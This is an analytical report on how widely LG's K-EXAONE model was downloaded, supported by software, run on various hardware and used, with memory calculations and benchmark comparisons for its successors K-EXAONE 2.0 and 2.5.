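For most models, Hugging Face measures downloads by counting requests for a short settings file, so a program that reads only that file counts as much as one that fetches all the weights. A company that loads K-EXAONE onto a new rented server every morning could add 30 downloads a month, while a company that copies it once and serves it to thousands of employees adds one.

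Two LG AI Research pages on Hugging Face, *LG's First Open-Weight Vision-Language Model for Industrial Intelligence* and *EXAONE 4.5*, provide 30-day figures for other LG models to compare with this number.

| Model | Parameters | Date of count | Downloads | Likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.5 | 33 billion | July 2026 | 279,000 | 177 |
| EXAONE 3.5, middle size | 7.8 billion | July 2026 | 228,000 | 158 |
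| K-EXAONE | 236 billion | May 2026 | 52,000 (period unclear) | 563 |
| EXAONE 4.0, larger size | 32 billion | July 2026 | 29,900 | 281 |
| EXAONE 4.0, smaller size | 1.2 billion | July 2026 | 20,200 | 185 |
| EXAONE Deep, largest size | 32 billion | July 2026 | 679 | 301 |

Likes are a poor guide to downloads here. K-EXAONE has the most likes in the table, but EXAONE 4.5 had at least five times as many downloads in a month with less than a third of the likes. EXAONE Deep is second in likes and has almost no downloads. People like a model once, usually around its launch, but programs download it repeatedly if someone has built it into a product or a test. This also explains the many downloads of EXAONE 3.5, which was more than a year and a half old by then and small enough to run on a good laptop.

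LG said that EXAONE 4.0 passed 500,000 downloads within two weeks of its release in July 2025. A year later, its two main versions had about 50,000 downloads in a month, roughly a twentieth of the launch rate. LG's January publicity for K-EXAONE, as Digital Today reported it, included the model's trending rank but no download count. It would not have been surprising if K-EXAONE had fewer downloads than EXAONE 4.0, since almost any computer can run the smaller EXAONE 4.0.

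SK Telecom's A.X K1, a 519-billion-parameter rival in the sovereign AI project, showed 8,764 downloads on 11 January. Without a figure for K-EXAONE from the same week, it is unclear which model had more downloads.

### Quantized and fine-tuned versions

Hugging Face counts downloads of compressed and retrained copies separately, so K-EXAONE's download count does not include them. Hugging Face links these copies to the original model only if their makers name it as the base model.

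The best-documented copies are conversions for particular programs or chips. They include FuriosaAI's 4-bit version and LG's own version in GGUF, the file format used by the program llama.cpp. Five models on Hugging Face, including LG's GGUF version, cite the technical report.

The usual method of fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer stores each weight along with its planned change and running averages of past changes. K-EXAONE would therefore need 3.8 terabytes, or 48 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Methods that use less memory freeze the weights and train a small add-on, but the whole model still has to fit in memory. Hobbyists, who make many of the fine-tuned models on Hugging Face, therefore have good reason to pick a smaller model.

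### Who added software support

A program can run K-EXAONE only if it includes code for the model's architecture. Researchers mostly use Transformers, Hugging Face's library. vLLM and SGLang serve a model to many users at once, while llama.cpp and Apple's MLX run models on personal computers.

MLX was among the first projects to add support for K-EXAONE. The developer kernelpool submitted the code, *Add K-EXAONE MoE* (2026), on 3 January 2026, three days after the release, and the project accepted it two days later. Kernelpool apparently has no connection to LG, so the contribution is some of the best evidence that outsiders were interested enough in K-EXAONE to work on it.

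LG staff added K-EXAONE support to Transformers. NewReleases' *New Model additions* credits the K-EXAONE code in version 5.1.0, from February, to an account called nuxlear. Hugging Face's profile page *Junwon Hwang* shows that the account belongs to Hwang, a co-author of LG's report on EXAONE 4.5. The release notes also describe K-EXAONE as a model that "excels" in reasoning and other areas, which reads like LG's own description rather than Hugging Face's opinion.

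LG at first maintained a fork (a separate, modified copy) of SGLang. Users of a fork have to trust an extra supplier and may miss updates to the main version. In January qimcis asked the SGLang developers to support K-EXAONE directly, in a request titled *[Model] Support for new “Sovereign AI Foundation Model” project models*. The request covered the models of all five Korean teams, so it reflects interest in the national project as much as in LG's entry.

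vLLM's documentation includes a module for K-EXAONE, though it misnames the model "A22B". LG engineers may well have written that code too. When K-EXAONE 2.0 came out, LG again sent users to forks, this time of vLLM, SGLang and Transformers. The forks were in the accounts of Hwang and Kyungmin Lee. Hugging Face lists Lee as a member of LG AI Research.

In llama.cpp, support came early but needed correcting. NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b7737* records a fix for mismatched K-EXAONE settings, with Sigbjørn Skjæret as co-author.

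These programs support many models, including some that hardly anyone runs. Support makes K-EXAONE easier to use for developers who already want it, but it is weak evidence of how many do.

### How much memory the model needs

K-EXAONE's weights take about 472 gigabytes at 16 bits each, 236 at 8 bits and 118 at 4 bits. Real files are somewhat larger. In MLX, for example, each group of 64 weights normally shares two 16-bit numbers that convert the compressed values back, which adds half a bit per weight, or about 15 gigabytes. kernelpool's measurements on a Mac Studio desktop with an M3 Ultra chip closely match this estimate.

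| Bits per weight | Weights in theory | Measured peak memory | Tokens per second | Probability of ending the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 118 GB | 134 GB | 37.4 | 4% |
| 5 | 148 GB | – | – | 60% |
| 6 | 177 GB | 193 GB | 28.2 | 75% |
| 8 | 236 GB | 252 GB | 23.6 | 75% |

The last column shows a problem with the smallest version, the 4-bit one. When K-EXAONE finishes reasoning, it writes a marker before its answer. At a point where the 8-bit version had a 75 per cent chance of writing the marker, the 4-bit version had a 4 per cent chance, and its most likely next word was "But", so it tended to keep reasoning for a very long time. Adjusting the compression of individual layers didn't fix this, and kernelpool recommended at least 5 bits. Other 4-bit formats, including FuriosaAI's, may not have the same fault.

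The developer also published a sample answer from the 6-bit version to the question of who Albert Einstein was. The model generated 1,556 tokens of reasoning and answer in 55 seconds. The result was fluent and mostly right, but it wrongly described Einstein as Swiss from 1896 to 1901. He was stateless in those years and became Swiss in 1901.

A desktop computer can reach these speeds because it reads only the 23 billion active parameters to produce each token. A dense model with 236 billion parameters would be about ten times slower on the same machine.

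The model also needs memory for the text it is working on. For every earlier token, each attention layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to recompute them. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* gives eight pairs of such lists per layer, with 128 numbers in each. At two bytes per number, one token takes up this much in one layer:

2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes

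Only 12 of the 48 layers keep this data for the whole text. At the maximum length, they need:

12 × 262,144 × 4,096 ≈ 12.9 gigabytes

Of K-EXAONE's 48 layers, 36 keep only the last 128 tokens, which adds about 19 megabytes to memory use. If all 48 layers attended to the whole text, a single conversation would need about 52 gigabytes.

LG also advertised a 70 per cent cut in memory and computation compared with EXAONE 4.0. The memory figure could be true of the stored keys and values, but not of total memory, because K-EXAONE's weights are more than seven times as large. EXAONE 4.0 has 64 layers, of which 16 attend to the whole text and 48 to a window of 4,096 tokens. On that basis, K-EXAONE needs 70 per cent less memory for keys and values with a text of about 7,500 tokens, but only 31 per cent less at 131,072 tokens, the most that EXAONE 4.0 can handle. The saving is smaller for the long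 documents that LG promoted the model for.

### Whether it runs on A100-class processors

The Korea Times (2026) quotes LG as saying that K-EXAONE performs at frontier level "even on A100-class graphics processing units", which would let organizations with limited resources use it. The A100 is a data-centre processor that Nvidia introduced in 2020, with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory. One A100 can't hold K-EXAONE even at 4 bits, so whether LG's claim holds for an organization depends on how many A100s it has.

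| Weights | Practical number of 80 GB A100s | Memory left over | Full-length conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (472 GB) | 8 | 168 GB | 13 |
| 8 bits (236 GB) | 4 | 84 GB | 6 |
| 4 bits (about 133 GB with conversion numbers) | 2 | 27 GB | 2 |

These are upper limits because the software also needs some memory. Most conversations are far shorter than 262,144 tokens, however, so a real server could handle many more at once.

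LG's statement is correct for an organization with a server of four or eight A100s. The A100 cannot calculate directly with the 8-bit numbers that LG used in training, so it has to convert them to 16 bits first. Compression to 8 bits therefore saves memory on an A100 but doesn't speed up the arithmetic as it would on an H100.

Even the 4-bit version of K-EXAONE would need five of the largest consumer graphics cards, so LG's description of the model in December was misleading. According to Asia Business Daily, LG's presenter, Choi, said that it could run on mid- to low-tier processors and that small companies could use it immediately. Four rented A100s cost about $4,400 a month, at an assumed $1.50 an hour each. A start-up with steady traffic could afford that, but one with a few hundred questions a day would do better to pay by the token for another model.

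### FuriosaAI's chips and FriendliAI's hosting

FuriosaAI's 4-bit version runs on four of the company's RNGD cards, according to its documentation. The cards have 48 gigabytes of memory each, or 192 in total, which leaves room for about four full-length conversations. Programs written for OpenAI's interface can send questions to the server with few changes. Developers have to set one option correctly, or the model's raw reasoning can appear in the answers users see.

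This is a working alternative to Nvidia hardware, but FuriosaAI, as LG's partner, had a direct interest in building it. LG had already tested FuriosaAI's RNGD cards with other EXAONE models. FuriosaAI then announced that the two companies planned to offer RNGD servers to business customers, including LG's electronics, finance and telecommunications companies. Those plans concerned EXAONE models in general and don't show that any LG company runs K-EXAONE.

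Developers without their own hardware had the easiest access to K-EXAONE in January, through a free API at FriendliAI that LG funded until the 28th. This gave them time to try the model, though hardly enough to build a product on it.

In November 2026, FriendliAI listed K-EXAONE only for "dedicated endpoints", where a customer rents processors that nobody else uses and pays for them even while the model is idle. This explains why Artificial Analysis found no public API in August although a company was hosting the model. A public API would let anyone open an account and pay for just a few thousand tokens. The catalogue LLM Reference also listed no active provider and no price for the model in November.

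Other cloud companies had little reason to offer K-EXAONE. They would have needed LG's agreement to sell access, and larger customers could get better benchmark scores from free Chinese models.

### Named users

The Korean benchmark *KLEAR* is among the clearest named users of K-EXAONE, since it ran the weights on its own hardware. It used the model only to test it, as did the people who tried K-EXAONE for the ministry's first evaluation.

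Digital Today reported in January that LG was doing joint research with Seoul National University, KAIST and the University of Michigan, the only foreign university of the three. LG AI Research says only that the work is meant to advance "next-generation AI technologies", so it may not involve K-EXAONE. LG also said it was offering more than 50 Korean graduate students internships working on K-EXAONE, which would make them temporary developers of the model more than users.

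Public bodies provide better evidence of practical use, but for a different model, EXAONE 4.5. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety uses it in a service for reporting safety hazards, and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety uses it to help review new drugs, according to 권 and 서 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 국내 최대 750B 'K-엑사원 2.0' 공개*. EXAONE 4.5 is well suited to a ministry that receives photographs of broken pavements because it can read images, which K-EXAONE cannot. It is also smaller, and at 16 bits it fits on a single 80-gigabyte processor.

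### K-EXAONE 2.0

LG replaced K-EXAONE after seven months with K-EXAONE 2.0, released on 31 July 2026. LG built the new model by upcycling K-EXAONE. It has 750 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and supports ten languages, with French, Italian, Polish and Portuguese added. Its knowledge cutoff is the second quarter of 2025, compared with December 2024 for K-EXAONE, according to Artificial Analysis.

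LG reported an average of 70.1 on 24 benchmarks, up from 63.3 for K-EXAONE. The 24 scores that LG AI Research published on the model's Hugging Face page average 73.3, compared with 66.9 for K-EXAONE, so LG must have chosen or weighted the tests differently in the announcement. The gain is between six and seven points either way.

| Benchmark | K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
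| OpenAI-MRCR (finding details in long texts) | 52.3 | 94.4 | 71.5 |
| ROK-FORTRESS (security and public safety) | 60.9 | 89.5 | 73.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 49.4 | 68.2 | 73.6 |
| PolyMath (mathematics in many languages) | 57.4 | 71.3 | 73.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 30.3 | 43.8 | 61.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.6 | 18.3 | 31.0 |
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional knowledge) | 67.3 | 69.1 | 75.8 |
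| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 83.8 | 83.5 | 86.0 |

The first five rows account for more than three-quarters of the net improvement across all 24 tests. K-EXAONE had been weak in all five areas except perhaps mathematics, so LG applied the extra size and training where they were most needed. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored slightly lower than K-EXAONE on four tests. The Chinese model GLM-5.1, which is almost the same size as K-EXAONE 2.0, beat it on 18 of the 24.

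Lim Woohyung, co-head of LG AI Research, conceded in August that the improvement "may look somewhat gradual", 박 reported in Korean. Lim called the larger size a necessary step towards competing with the biggest foreign models. SK Telecom had made a similar choice with its second model, which has 688 billion parameters, according to *A.X K2*.

K-EXAONE 2.0's larger size makes it a poor replacement for some users of the first model. At 8 bits its weights take 750 gigabytes, more than a server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s can hold, while the first model fits on four. This time LG published 8-bit and 4-bit versions itself, so users need not convert the weights themselves, but even the 4-bit version needs more than 400 gigabytes.

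Early downloads were modest. In August, LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE-2.0* showed 1,610 downloads and 136 likes for the main version, and between 700 and 1,300 downloads for each of the three variants. A copy of the model's own page from 25 August showed 3,334 downloads of the main version over the previous month. The freer licence evidently didn't produce a rush of downloads in the first weeks, though the hardware requirements would have limited downloads anyway.

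### The K-EXAONE 2.5 API

On 9 November, LG opened a free API for K-EXAONE 2.5 to developers, companies and research institutions, which sign up on LG's platform. The model is K-EXAONE 2.0 with further training, and LG calls it a technology-validation model for the next round of the sovereign AI project.

LG said that the model's combined score on 24 measures had risen by more than 70 per cent in eight weeks, as 황 reported. This can't be the same score as the average of 70.1 that LG gave for K-EXAONE 2.0 in July, because a 70 per cent increase would bring that to 119 out of 100. LG must have used harder tests or combined the results differently, so the two scores can't be compared to measure progress.

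On AutomationBench, a test of office automation, K-EXAONE 2.5 scored 74.6, about level with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 74.9 and ahead of GLM 5.3 at 71.6. It scored 78.0 on the web research test BrowseComp, up from K-EXAONE's 31.4. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of software work, it scored 59.2 against DeepSeek's 58.4. LG ran these tests itself. If outside testers confirm the results, LG has largely caught up with two strong Chinese models in the kind of work where K-EXAONE was weakest.

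For most developers, the free API is more practical than the original weights because they don't need their own hardware to use it. However, it gives them less control, since LG can change the model or end the service, as it ended the free trial in January.

### Use outside South Korea

Nobody has published figures for the use of K-EXAONE by country. Hugging Face doesn't show where a model's downloads come from, and people who run the weights on their own machines don't have to report it. The developers who worked on MLX and SGLang used pseudonyms, so their locations are uncertain too.

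LG and FriendliAI could disclose more about how K-EXAONE was used. Their records from the free API in January should show how many accounts used the model, roughly where those accounts were based, and how many returned after the first day. LG's new platform will collect similar records for K-EXAONE 2.5.
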